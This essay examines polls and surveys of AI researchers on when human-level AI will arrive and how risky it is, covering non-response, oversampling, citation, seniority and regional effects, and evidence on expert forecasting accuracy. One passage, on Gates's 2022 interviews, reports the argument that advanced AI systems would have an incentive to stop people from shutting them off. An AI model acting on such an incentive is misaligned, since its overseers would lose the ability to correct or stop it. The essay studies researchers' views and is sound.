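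The median answer among the TOP100, the most-cited authors, was 2050, ten years later than the AGI participants' median of 2040. If at least nine of the 29 TOP100 respondents named 2040 or an earlier year, which is quite possible given their median, the interval around that median would reach back to 2040. The ten-year gap between the groups could then easily be an accident of who replied.

The mean is even less reliable. The TOP100's dates for a 50% chance had a standard deviation of 110 years, so the margin of error around their mean of 2072 is about 34 years with the correction and 40 without it. These margins are rough, because a few very distant dates produced most of the spread.

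Each median would also rest on fewer than 29 dates if any respondents answered "never". If the TOP100's respondents chose "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI as often as the whole sample did, about five of them gave that answer, and their median of 2070 rests on 24 dates. Counting those five as later than any date would move the median from halfway between the 12th and 13th dates to the 15th.

### Who stays silent, and why

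Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would ignore the questionnaire. To check, they picked 17 of the TOP100 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Two did. Their reported differences from the group imply average dates of about 2025 for a 50% chance of HLMI and about 2030 for a 90% chance. If the other non-respondents held similar views, the published dates are much later than the TOP100 as a whole would have given.

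Two answers can't show that. Even if the authors who hadn't replied held the same range of views as the others, two picked at random would both give dates earlier than the group's median a quarter of the time. And these two weren't picked at random, since the other 15 were pressed too and still didn't answer. People who found the subject interesting were probably easier to persuade. Müller and Bostrom also pressed 11 people from PT-AI, the theorists' conference, and got one answer, whose date for a 50% chance was 55 years later than that group's median. They called the sample too small for confident judgment. AI Impacts' record of the Fellows poll mentions no similar check on the 113 Fellows who didn't answer.

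Some people do refuse because of their opinions. Hubert Dreyfus, who was in the PT-AI group, not the TOP100, told the organisers, "I wouldn’t think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. Refusals like his remove late dates and "never" answers, and so make a group look more confident about HLMI than it is.

But plenty of sceptics did answer, perhaps because the invitation asked them to. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* prints remarks that respondents added, without identifying each person's group. Mark Bishop argued that the definition of HLMI forced an answer of "never" on the dates and zero on superintelligence. Tom Ziemke complained that two of the questions made non-believers assume that HLMI would exist, and doubted that anyone could interpret the answers. On danger, Stuart Russell wrote that it was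 time for the field "to grow up", while Stephen Muggleton attributed the fear of AI largely to sales of books and films.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, answered Müller and Bostrom's survey but declined the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined after reading the questions, because many of them took what he called the "AI-doomer" perspective. He also objected to having to assume that someone will eventually build HLMI. Müller and Bostrom had required the same assumption, so that can't have been his only reason. In his comment on their survey, he doubted that anyone would have an incentive to build HLMI with broad powers to act, and thought it unlikely that such machines would get around that limit by manipulating people. Someone with those views would probably give catastrophe a low probability,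 so the average estimate of danger goes up when people like him decline.

Others don't have the time. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey because she doesn't generally respond to strangers who email her with extra work. She told Scientific American that the people who do respond are likely to be more junior, since they get less email or are keen to have their voices heard. This changes the forecasts only if senior researchers think differently from junior ones, but it makes any broad survey a poor source for the opinions of eminent researchers.

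The figures support Mitchell's hunch. Grace and colleagues looked up public data on random samples of 369 people who had answered the 2023 survey and 589 who hadn't. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. The overall response rate was 15%, so about 10% of these authors answered. People who worked in industry were also 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so the survey probably missed many senior researchers at companies as well. Among respondents, citation count had no significant effect on the date they gave for HLMI, which suggests that the shortage of highly cited authors didn't move the forecast much. But that comparison leaves out any highly cited authors who refused to answer because of their views.

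Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, suggests that at most about 10% of non-respondents refuse for that kind of reason. She bases this on what she calls a tiny informal poll, and thinks the real number is probably lower. In the 2023 survey, 10% of non-respondents would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at zero, the true median would be the answer that now stands at about the 45th percentile. According to AI Impacts, that answer is still 5%.

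For the Fellows, 10% of the non-respondents is 11 people. If all 11 would have said "never" and the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did, the share saying "never" would rise from 25% to 29%. Chance error could produce a larger change than that. But Grace's figure comes from a survey of ordinary authors, and eminent people may refuse on principle more often because they are more likely to have taken a public position.

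AI Impacts could also test for the opposite bias, in which worried people are especially keen to take part. It excluded everyone who had given more than a little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the median risk of extinction or a similar disaster among the rest was still 5%. A poll of 29 people is too small to split this way. Etzioni had 80 respondents but asked them only one question, so he couldn't group them by their other answers.

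### Adding senior people to a broad survey

A pollster can find out what eminent researchers think without a separate poll by inviting extra senior people to a broad survey, which is called oversampling. Everyone answers the same questions at the same time, so a difference between the senior researchers and the rest can't come from the wording or the year. The pollster then weights the answers so that the extra senior people don't skew the overall result.

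Suppose a field has 10,000 authors, of whom 500 are senior, and a poll's organisers can send 2,000 invitations. If they choose recipients at random, about 100 will be senior authors, and at a response rate of 10% only ten of those will answer. If 40% of all senior authors would answer "never" to some question, an estimate of that share from ten answers would have a margin of error of 30 points, which is too wide to be useful.

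Instead, the organisers invite all 500 senior authors and 1,500 of the others.

| | Senior authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| In the field | 500 | 9,500 |
| Invited | 500 | 1,500 |
| Answered | 50 (10%) | 225 (15%) |
| Said "never" | 20 (40%) | 45 (20%) |
| Authors that each answer stands for | 10 | about 42 |

Adding up the answers without weighting gives 65 out of 275, or 24%. That is too high because senior authors gave 18% of the answers but make up only 5% of the field. Counting each senior answer as 10 authors and each other answer as about 42 lowers the overall figure to 21%. This figure has a margin of error of 5 points, compared with a little under 5 for the random invitations, so the extra senior answers reduce its precision very little.

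The organisers can now also compare the two groups. They differ by 20 points, with a margin of about 15, so the difference is probably real. Detecting a ten-point difference would take more than 100 answers from senior authors, over a fifth of all those in the field. At a 10% response rate, there wouldn't be enough of them to invite. The same shortage affects existing data. When Grace and colleagues compared HLMI forecasts by citation count in 2023, the top quarter contained just 57 people.

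Weighting can make up for a group that responds less often than others, but only if the senior people who answered are typical of those who didn't. To test that, the organisers have to follow up with a random sample of those who didn't answer and get nearly all of them to reply. Suppose Etzioni had randomly picked 30 of the 113 Fellows who didn't answer and telephoned them until 28 did, and 14 of those said "never". He could then have estimated that about half of the 113 held that view, and that the share among all 193 Fellows was close to 40% rather than 25%.

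Müller and Bostrom's attempt to survey 17 authors had the right design but failed because only two replied. Paying respondents might help. In a pilot for the 2023 survey, AI Impacts offered some people $50 and others nothing, and those offered money responded at a substantially higher rate. It then offered $50 to everyone, although that amount may motivate the head of a laboratory less than a doctoral student.

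## Do senior and highly cited researchers forecast differently from their colleagues?

Comparing respondents within a single survey by citation count or career length is the cleanest way to test whether eminence affects forecasts, since they all answered the same questions at the same time. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the TOP100's median date matched that of the much less eminent Greek researchers, but the two groups together had only 55 people. The broad surveys have many more respondents, and their organisers collected data on citations and careers.

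A conference survey reaches senior researchers only if they still publish at the conferences it covers or are listed as authors on their students' papers there. It would miss a Fellow who retired in 2005, for example. Highly cited authors are also less likely to reply. The surveys' evidence about eminent researchers therefore comes from those who are still active, mostly in machine learning.

### What the 2016 answers can rule out

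Grace and colleagues ran a regression on their 2016 survey to estimate how much each of several factors mattered while holding the others constant. It predicted the logarithm of the number of years each respondent expected to wait for an even chance of HLMI. The factors were the logarithm of citation count, years since starting a PhD, gender, region of first degree, and the form of the question.

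Respondents one standard deviation above the average in citations expected a wait about 10% shorter than otherwise similar people did (coefficient −0.10, standard error 0.13; e^−0.10 ≈ 0.90). Those one standard deviation above the average in seniority expected a wait about 10% longer (coefficient 0.10, standard error 0.13). Neither effect differs significantly from zero (p = 0.45 for citations and p = 0.47 for seniority).

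A non-significant result can mean that an effect is tiny or that the survey was too small to detect it. To tell which, we need to know the range of effects that fit the data and roughly how far eminent researchers are above the average in seniority and citations. The paper's comparison of respondents with non-respondents implies that one standard deviation is about nine years of seniority, or roughly a ninefold difference in citations. The average respondent had started a PhD 8.6 years earlier, and a typical one had a few hundred citations. Someone two standard deviations above the average, and so closer to the people on an elite list, would have started a PhD about 26 years earlier, or have tens of thousands of citations.

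| Distance above the average | Effect of citations on the expected wait (95% range) | Effect of seniority on the expected wait (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 30% shorter to 17% longer | 15% shorter to 42% longer |
| Two standard deviations | 52% shorter to 37% longer | 27% shorter to twice as long |

If the average respondent expected to wait 40 years, an author with tens of thousands of citations would expect to wait between 19 and 55 years, and a 26-year veteran between 29 and 81. The regression makes it unlikely that eminent researchers thought HLMI was centuries away while their colleagues thought it was decades away, but it can't rule out that veterans expected to wait twice as long as the average respondent. The estimate in the second row depends on the effect growing at the same rate far above the average, where the survey had few people.

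Eminent researchers tend to have both long careers and many citations, and in this regression the two traits have opposite estimated effects. For someone one standard deviation above average on both, the effects nearly cancel, leaving an estimated difference of less than 1%.

### The surveys of 2019 and 2023

In late 2019 another team surveyed authors from the same two conferences, and 289 gave usable forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports the results, defines the event a little less strictly, as machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. As a group, the respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060.

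The effects of citations and career length had the opposite signs from those in 2016. Researchers with more citations predicted a slightly longer wait (coefficient 0.08, standard error 0.11), and those with more years since their first degree predicted a slightly shorter wait (−0.07, standard error 0.09). Again, neither effect was significant. Since both changed direction between surveys, they are probably small.

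Combining the two surveys narrows the range. If we average their coefficients, giving more weight to the more precise ones, a difference of one standard deviation changes the expected wait by about 1% for citations and 2% for career length. A researcher whose career is two standard deviations longer than average would expect a wait between 28% shorter and 28% longer than the average, so a doubling now looks unlikely. This calculation treats the two definitions of human-level AI as equivalent. It also assumes that Zhang and colleagues standardised their inputs too, as the size of their standard errors suggests.

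They also surveyed the 2016 respondents again and matched 49 new forecasts with the same people's old ones. This group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. Following the same people separates the effect of experience from that of belonging to an older generation, unlike comparing veterans with newcomers. The later date may mean that experience makes researchers more cautious, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and three years is a small part of a career.

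Grace and colleagues divided respondents to the 2023 survey into quarters by citation count, and separately by time in the field, and compared the quarters' forecasts for HLMI. Neither trait had a significant effect. Each quarter contained only 36 to 65 of the 1,714 people who forecast HLMI, probably because the team looked up public career data for a random sample of just 369 respondents.

With groups this small, a sizeable difference could go undetected. If individual answers were as scattered as the 2016 standard errors imply, the forecasts of two groups of 57 would have to differ by a factor of about 1.6 to be statistically significantly different. For example, if the least-cited quarter expected to wait 24 years, the most-cited quarter would have to expect about 38. The top quarter of conference authors is also not very select, since a researcher with 2,000 citations would probably have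 belonged to it in 2016.

Researchers have looked for a link between eminence and forecast dates in three surveys over seven years and found none. This evidence ends in 2023, before conference authors' forecast fell to 2042 in the December 2024 survey. Senior and junior researchers may have changed their forecasts by different amounts since then.

### Who worries about disaster

Eminent researchers might agree with their colleagues about when HLMI will arrive but disagree about how likely it is to turn out badly. Grace and colleagues also report how many respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction.

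| Group | Share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started a PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| In current field for 5 years or more | 54.4% |
| In current field for 10 years or more | 51.4% |
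| In current field for 20 years or more | 48.0% |

Eminent researchers appear less worried than their colleagues when they are chosen by career length, but not when they are chosen by citations. The share of respondents who gave disaster at least a 5% chance fell steadily with time in the field, though it was still nearly half in the longest-serving group. Respondents with at least 10,000 citations were almost exactly as worried as everyone else.

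The groups are nested, so a person with 25 years in the field counts in the total and in each of the last three rows. This makes the difference between veterans and newcomers look smaller than it is. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. If about half of the respondents belong in the "5 years or more" row, roughly 61% of the newer half must have given disaster at least a 5% chance. Nesting may also make the decline look smoother than it is, because a few unworried veterans would lower all three figures.

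The table gives no group sizes, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the drop to 48.0%. The longest-serving group would need about 100 members for a ten-point gap to exceed its margin of error, and it may well have fewer. The drop is also much smaller when respondents are grouped by when they started a PhD. The share was 54.7% among those who had started by 2003, about 20 years before the survey. The two measures can differ because some people did a PhD in another subject and moved into AI much later.

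Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect on this question. That is fair for citations, but the decline with time in the field is worth testing in a larger sample. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) cites a reanalysis of the 2022 AI Impacts survey as similarly showing more concern among early-career respondents on three questions, though by varying amounts.

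Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 suggest that more eminent researchers are more concerned about advanced AI. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented two arguments for concern: that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Researchers who found the arguments invalid had a lower average h-index than those who found both valid. A researcher with an h-index of 30 has 30 papers with at least 30 citations each. Researchers who expected AGI sooner also tended to have a higher h-index, but the error bars overlapped.

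Age made little difference in the interviews. Researchers who rejected the arguments were, if anything, a couple of years younger. Researchers at higher-ranked universities tended to be more sympathetic to the arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among the 67 people for whom Gates could compare university rank and sympathy.

These interviews are weaker evidence than a survey would be. The analysis covered dozens of pairs of traits without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the links are probably due to chance. Gates was also looking for ways to interest researchers in AI safety, and recorded how people responded to a case for worrying rather than what they had thought beforehand. Established researchers may simply be more willing to discuss an unusual argument. Still, the interviews don't support the idea that only researchers with modest records are concerned.

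The survey with the most respondents, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the question. It covers 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. When it asked respondents what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. That figure isn't comparable with the 57.8% in the AI Impacts survey, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

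O'Donovan and colleagues planned to compare these worries by gender, type of employer and three of the respondents' opinions, such as whether AGI is inevitable, but not by citation count or seniority. Their sample would be large enough for those two comparisons as well. If a tenth of the respondents had spent 20 years in the field, the margin of error for that group would be about five points, half the gap in the 2023 table.

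### Region as a rival explanation

The region of a respondent's first degree was strongly associated with their forecast in the same regression, where citations and seniority barely mattered. Grace and colleagues found that the gap between the 2016 forecasts from Asia (30 years) and North America (74 years) persisted when they held the other traits constant. The coefficient for North America relative to Asia was 1.05 (standard error 0.21), which means a forecast wait almost three times as long. For Europe, the wait was about 1.7 times as long as for Asia.

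Region alone could therefore make the dates forecast by an elite list considerably later. Suppose that 70% of the people on a list took their first degrees in North America, 20% in Europe and 10% in Asia. Among the 2016 respondents, the shares were 25%, 27% and 31%, with the rest from elsewhere or unknown. If everyone on the list thought like other respondents from their own region, their typical predicted wait would be about 50% longer than that of the whole sample, for example 60 years instead of 40.

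The people who answered again in 2019 are a small real example. Only 14% of them had first degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. In 2016, the matched respondents had given a date of 2062, compared with 2058 for the full sample, calculated the same way. The difference is in the direction we would expect, but it is only four years and could be chance.

#### Do the elite lists lean towards North America?

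Many of the TOP100 were based in the United States, but the AI Impacts surveys classify people by where they studied, not where they work. Many survey respondents with Asian first degrees now live outside Asia, so many of the TOP100 researchers in the United States may also have studied elsewhere.

Region also can't explain why the TOP100 gave an earlier date (2050) than the first AI Impacts respondents (2061). A larger share of North Americans should have made the TOP100's date later, though the easier definition of HLMI in the TOP100's questionnaire may have more than offset that effect.

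The regional explanation is plausible for the AAAI Fellows but untested. The AAAI was founded as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, so its Fellows may well come disproportionately from North America. The AAAI publishes their names, so someone could look up where the Fellows as a whole took their first degrees, but not where the 80 anonymous respondents did. If most of the 80 studied in North America, some of their caution about superintelligence could reflect region. The 2016 regression can't show how much, because it concerns HLMI and the Fellows gave no exact dates.

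#### A gap that depends on the question and the year

The regional difference doesn't reflect a general tendency to give earlier or later dates. In 2016 some respondents also estimated when machines could take over particular jobs, and the table gives the median number of years they expected this to take.

| Job | First degree in Asia | First degree in Europe | First degree in North America |
|---|---|---|---|
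| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| All occupations | 104 | 131 | 169 |

Respondents from Asia and North America gave almost the same date for automating truck driving, but their dates for automating all occupations were about 64 years apart. These figures are noisy, since the Asian group gave a later date for AI researchers than for all occupations, which include AI researchers. Still, the figures suggest that the regional make-up of a list of respondents matters most for broad questions about the distant future, such as those in the polls by Etzioni and by Müller and Bostrom.

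The gap also appears to have narrowed. In the 2019 survey, respondents from Asia again expected a shorter wait than those from North America, with a coefficient of −0.47. Zhang and colleagues describe the wait as 49% shorter, but on a logarithmic scale that coefficient corresponds to about 38%. They also warn that none of their significant results would remain significant after correcting for the number of traits they tested.

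By 2023, respondents from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. They made up 39% of those who forecast HLMI and whose region was known. If they made up only 10% of an elite list, the same regional views would move the overall forecast about three years later. A regionally unbalanced list would therefore have distorted a poll much more in 2016 than in 2023.

Region may also affect answers about danger. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 10% among respondents from Asia and 5% among those from Europe and North America. But on the broader question about long-run outcomes, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% among respondents from both Asia and North America. A poll of elite researchers that included few educated in Asia might therefore produce a lower median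 than a broad survey on the extinction question, but a similar one on the broader question.

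## Are eminent researchers better forecasters?

When a poll of eminent AI researchers disagrees with a broad survey, the poll deserves more weight only if eminent researchers forecast more accurately. Even if they and their colleagues give similar dates for HLMI in the same survey, that doesn't show which group is more accurate. Nobody can check forecasts of HLMI until it arrives or the dates pass, so for now the evidence has to come from other fields and from the few AI forecasts that can already be checked.

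Experience improves prediction under some conditions. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, give the example of weather forecasters, who see within days whether they were right. Experts do worse when feedback is weak or when they have to adapt to a new situation. AI researchers learn quickly from their experiments which methods work, but they get almost no feedback on their long-range forecasts, because someone who made a forecast in 2016 about 2050 will usually have retired before anyone can check it.

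### Tetlock's experts and the cost of fame

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting, using questions about politics and economics. According to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, he collected predictions from 284 experts over 20 years. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the experts made 82,361 predictions, which were no more accurate than random guesses.

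Tetlock puts it less harshly in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. He credits political experts with asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, but says they are "not very good at forecasting" and often act as if they were.

According to the summary that Reason quotes, experts were less reliable forecasters the better known they were and the more often journalists quoted them. Beyond a certain point, experts with deeper knowledge were also less accurate. The Journal of Accountancy reports Tetlock's explanation that famous experts do worse because they make overblown forecasts. He told Knowledge at Wharton that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention.

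Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, so overconfident forecasts score badly when they are wrong. Tetlock recalls that before the 2016 American presidential election, the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning, while the most overconfident gave her 95% to 98%. Because she lost, the first group would score 0.49 and the second between 0.90 and 0.96. Etzioni didn't ask the Fellows for probabilities, so nobody can check them for overconfidence in this way.

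Tetlock's finding about fame is hard to apply directly to the AAAI Fellows or the TOP100. His famous experts were famous with journalists, who like confident predictions, whereas AAAI fellowships and high citation counts reflect the opinion of other researchers. The finding is a stronger warning against samples chosen by reputation, such as the people a journalist would think of interviewing. But Tetlock argued that busy academic specialists also judge scholars in distant fields by their affiliation and fame, because they have no time to assess the work itself.

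### Status and accuracy among scientists

In 2010, Burgman and colleagues tested scientists more directly, running six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in medicine, epidemiology, ecology and related fields. Participants ranged from novices to people with decades of experience. Each person gave a short account of their career, then everyone rated themselves and the others from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions. The researchers measured each person's status by the average rating the others gave them.

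The experts then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field. Burgman and colleagues took the questions from sources such as unpublished experimental results, so the experts couldn't answer from memory. After seeing and, in most cases, discussing one another's estimates, the experts answered again.

People agreed closely about who the best experts were, even after hearing only a one-minute introduction. In every workshop, those with more years of experience had significantly higher status. But status was a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues measured the correlation between status and accuracy before and after discussion in each workshop, and none of the 12 correlations was statistically significant.

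The groups were small, so a real link between status and accuracy could have gone undetected. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.444 to be significant, and one workshop of that size fell just short at 0.441. In nine of the 12 correlations, higher status went with greater accuracy. Combining the six workshops, with more weight on the larger ones, gives a correlation of about 0.19 before discussion and 0.18 after it, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 0.37. Status may therefore have helped a little, but a correlation of 0.19 would mean that it accounted for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

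In all six workshops, the group's estimates improved after discussion, and their average was about as accurate as the best-regarded member's estimates, or more accurate. The main exception was a workshop in which that member slightly beat the group. This favours polling a group over relying on one authority, but it doesn't favour a poll of eminent researchers over a broader survey, since both average many people's answers. Neither kind of poll includes the discussion that helped in the workshops.

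A later exercise on the Great Barrier Reef, described in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had similar results. Among its 76 participants, professors and people with doctorates did not do clearly better than the others, and age made no clear difference. There was some evidence that the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had published nothing. This suggests that further distinction adds little once someone has published, as everyone in a broad survey of AI authors has.

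*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* tested whether researchers could predict which published laboratory findings would hold up when other teams repeated the work. They did slightly worse on studies in their own specialty, with a Brier score of 0.61 compared with 0.52 on other studies, though the difference could be due to chance. They were also more optimistic about their own specialty, giving a 75% or higher chance of success in 63% of their forecasts there, compared with 51% elsewhere. AI Impacts suspected the same optimism in people who work on AGI. But cancer researchers with a higher h-index made more accurate forecasts, which is some of the best evidence in favour of asking eminent scientists.

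### Testing experts instead of ranking them

A pollster who doubts that rank is a good guide can test the experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method for this, which he calls the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe how it works:

1. Experts answer the questions that matter, along with about ten calibration questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.
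2. For each question, the expert gives a median estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value.
3. The analysts count how many true values fall inside and outside the ranges, and calculate how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to do this badly by chance. This is the expert's statistical accuracy.
4. They multiply it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because a range wide enough to include everything is useless.
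5. The result becomes the expert's weight when the analysts average everyone's answers. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight at all.

For example, an expert who gives ten 90% ranges should expect one true value to fall outside its range. A well-calibrated expert would have three or more misses about 7% of the time, four or more about 1% of the time, and five or more about 0.2% of the time.

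Most experts fail this test. Of the 320 established experts in 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, only 87 had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. About a third scored below 0.0001. In one study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, only two of the nine experts received any weight. Combining those two experts' estimates gave medians similar to those from weighting all nine equally, but equal weighting gave ranges that were 34% wider on average.

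*On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, by Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang, is especially relevant to the TOP100 because it also compares tested weights with weights based on citations. The study used seven panels of internationally known experts on the consequences of nuclear accidents. Each expert's citation weight depended on how many papers by other panel members cited that expert. The table gives the statistical accuracy of each panel's combined answers, where higher is better.

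| Panel | Weighted by citations | Weighted by test results | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Internal radiation dose | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Soil and plants | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Animals | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Wet deposition | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| Dry deposition | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.002 |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

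Tested weights did best in every panel, but they had an unfair advantage because the analysts scored them on the same questions used to set them. Comparing citation weights with equal weights is fairer. On the combined score, which also rewards narrow ranges, citation weights beat equal weights in five of the seven panels, although the paper's text gives four. Citations were therefore some guide to who was accurate, but they could also mislead badly. In the panel on early health effects, the most-cited experts tended to be the least accurate. That panel also had one member whom no other member had cited, and whom a poll of only highly cited people would have missed. When Cooke and colleagues removed that person, the panel's statistical accuracy with tested weights fell from 0.39 to 0.02.

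To remove the unfair advantage, researchers can set the weights with some calibration questions and score them on the rest. Weights set this way beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed. But none of those studies had true values for the questions that mattered, so even this test assumes that skill on the calibration questions carries over to them. Cooke also has an interest in his own method. According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), critics object that the weights depend heavily on which calibration questions the analysts choose, and that the scoring doesn't always make honesty an expert's best strategy. Colson and Cooke reply that it does over a large number of questions.

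Nobody tested the Fellows or the TOP100 in this way. Etzioni could have asked each Fellow for 90% ranges on ten quantities that would be known within a year, such as the best score on a language test or the price of a given amount of computing, and then weighted their answers about superintelligence by how well they did.

Doing this for AI has two problems. First, if progress in general is faster than researchers expect, they will get most of the calibration questions wrong for the same reason, so ten questions may be little more informative than two or three. Second, someone who can predict next year's test scores may be no better than others at predicting the 2040s. Colson and Cooke warn that when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, there may be no predictive expertise to find. The arrival of superintelligence depends on how much companies invest and what governments allow, as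 well as on technical questions.

### Does the age of the cohort matter?

Most of the people in the two elite polls became known before deep learning took off, or for work in other parts of AI. They might underrate a method they never used, or not want it to succeed where theirs had failed. The physicist Max Planck thought science in general worked this way, and wrote that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die, rather than because they change their minds.

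Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for this effect in the life sciences. They identified 452 star scientists who died while still active, and compared their subfields with similar ones whose stars survived. After a star died, the star's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier work, and wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the stars while they were alive.

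This is evidence about who enters a field, and nobody in the study made forecasts. A scientist can deter rivals and still have an excellent sense of where the field is going. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure. More usefully for judging elite polls, they mention in passing that several tests have found little support for the claim that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices.

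There is also a case for trusting older researchers, who remember the field's two failed booms. Someone who entered the field in 2013 had seen only success by 2016, and might have extrapolated from an unusually good few years. But older researchers can give those failures too much weight, since they don't show that a third boom will fail, particularly if it relies on a different method.

Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, apparently didn't expect human-level machines much sooner than the other Fellows did. In 2023 he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Someone with that view in 2016 would have given Etzioni the same answer as most of the Fellows who had worked on logic and planning. This is some evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity with deep learning made people sceptical, since in that case its pioneers should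 have expected human-level machines much sooner.

### How the old forecasts have turned out

Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) observes that people read The Economist's predictions avidly each December and then forget them. Writers do still cite polls of eminent AI researchers, but they seldom check the forecasts against what happened, even though some of the predicted dates have now passed.

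| Poll | Answers that have proved too early | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 (62 answers) | 18 people who said 20 years or less, and probably 19 who said 50 | None |
| AI@50, 2006, simulating every aspect of human intelligence (123 votes) | 5%, who said within 10 years | 2031 |
| AI@50, 2006, understanding the brain well enough to simulate thought (110 votes) | 11%, who said within 10 years | 2031 |
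| AAAI Fellows, 2016 (80 answers) | None | March 2041 |

The 50 years in Michie's questionnaire ran out in 2022. Few people would say that machines then had roughly the intelligence of an adult human, though OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the 50-year forecast could generously be called nearly right. The 25 people who chose "more than 50 years" have been right so far, but their answer was easier to get right because it covered every date from 2023 onwards. If human-level machines arrive in the 2030s, the people who said 50 years will have been much closer than someone who chose "more than 50" with the year 2300 in mind.

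The first ten years covered by Etzioni's question ended in March 2026. Superintelligence as the question defined it had not arrived, and none of the 80 Fellows had said it would, so all of them were right. But almost everyone else would have been right too. Someone with the median views of the TOP100 would have put the chance of superintelligence by then at no more than about 7%, and someone with those of the AGI participants at no more than about 17%. Their Brier scores would be at most 0.005 and 0.03, compared with 0 for a Fellow who was certain it wouldn't arrive and 0.25 for someone who gave it a 50% chance. So we can't tell from the first ten years whether the Fellows forecast better than the enthusiasts.

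March 2041 will be a much harder test. If superintelligence has arrived by then, 74 of the 80 Fellows will have been wrong. If it hasn't, the six who expected it between 2026 and 2041 will have been wrong, and the forecasts of the 54 who chose "more than 25 years" will remain unresolved. So will those of the 20 who said "never", which the arrival of superintelligence could disprove at any time but no date can confirm.

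The TOP100's forecasts are even harder to score because they were probabilities. Their median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2024. HLMI had not arrived by then, but that doesn't show they were wrong, since a 10% chance of HLMI means a 90% chance of no HLMI.

Recent forecasts of smaller steps suggest that experts now underestimate how fast AI is advancing. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute compared its LEAP panel's forecasts with recent benchmark results and concluded that the median expert was probably underestimating progress by a substantial margin. In a tournament the Institute ran in 2022, participants forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median forecast was 2030 among specialists and 2035 among superforecasters, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores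 in July 2025. Both groups expected this too late, though the specialists were closer, which is slight evidence that knowing the field helps.

This is a reason not to be reassured by the Fellows' accurate record up to 2026. People can be right that superintelligence won't arrive within ten years and still be badly wrong about how fast machines are approaching it. But benchmarks are narrow, and companies work hard to score well on them, so a panel can underestimate scores without misjudging the time to superintelligence by the same proportion.

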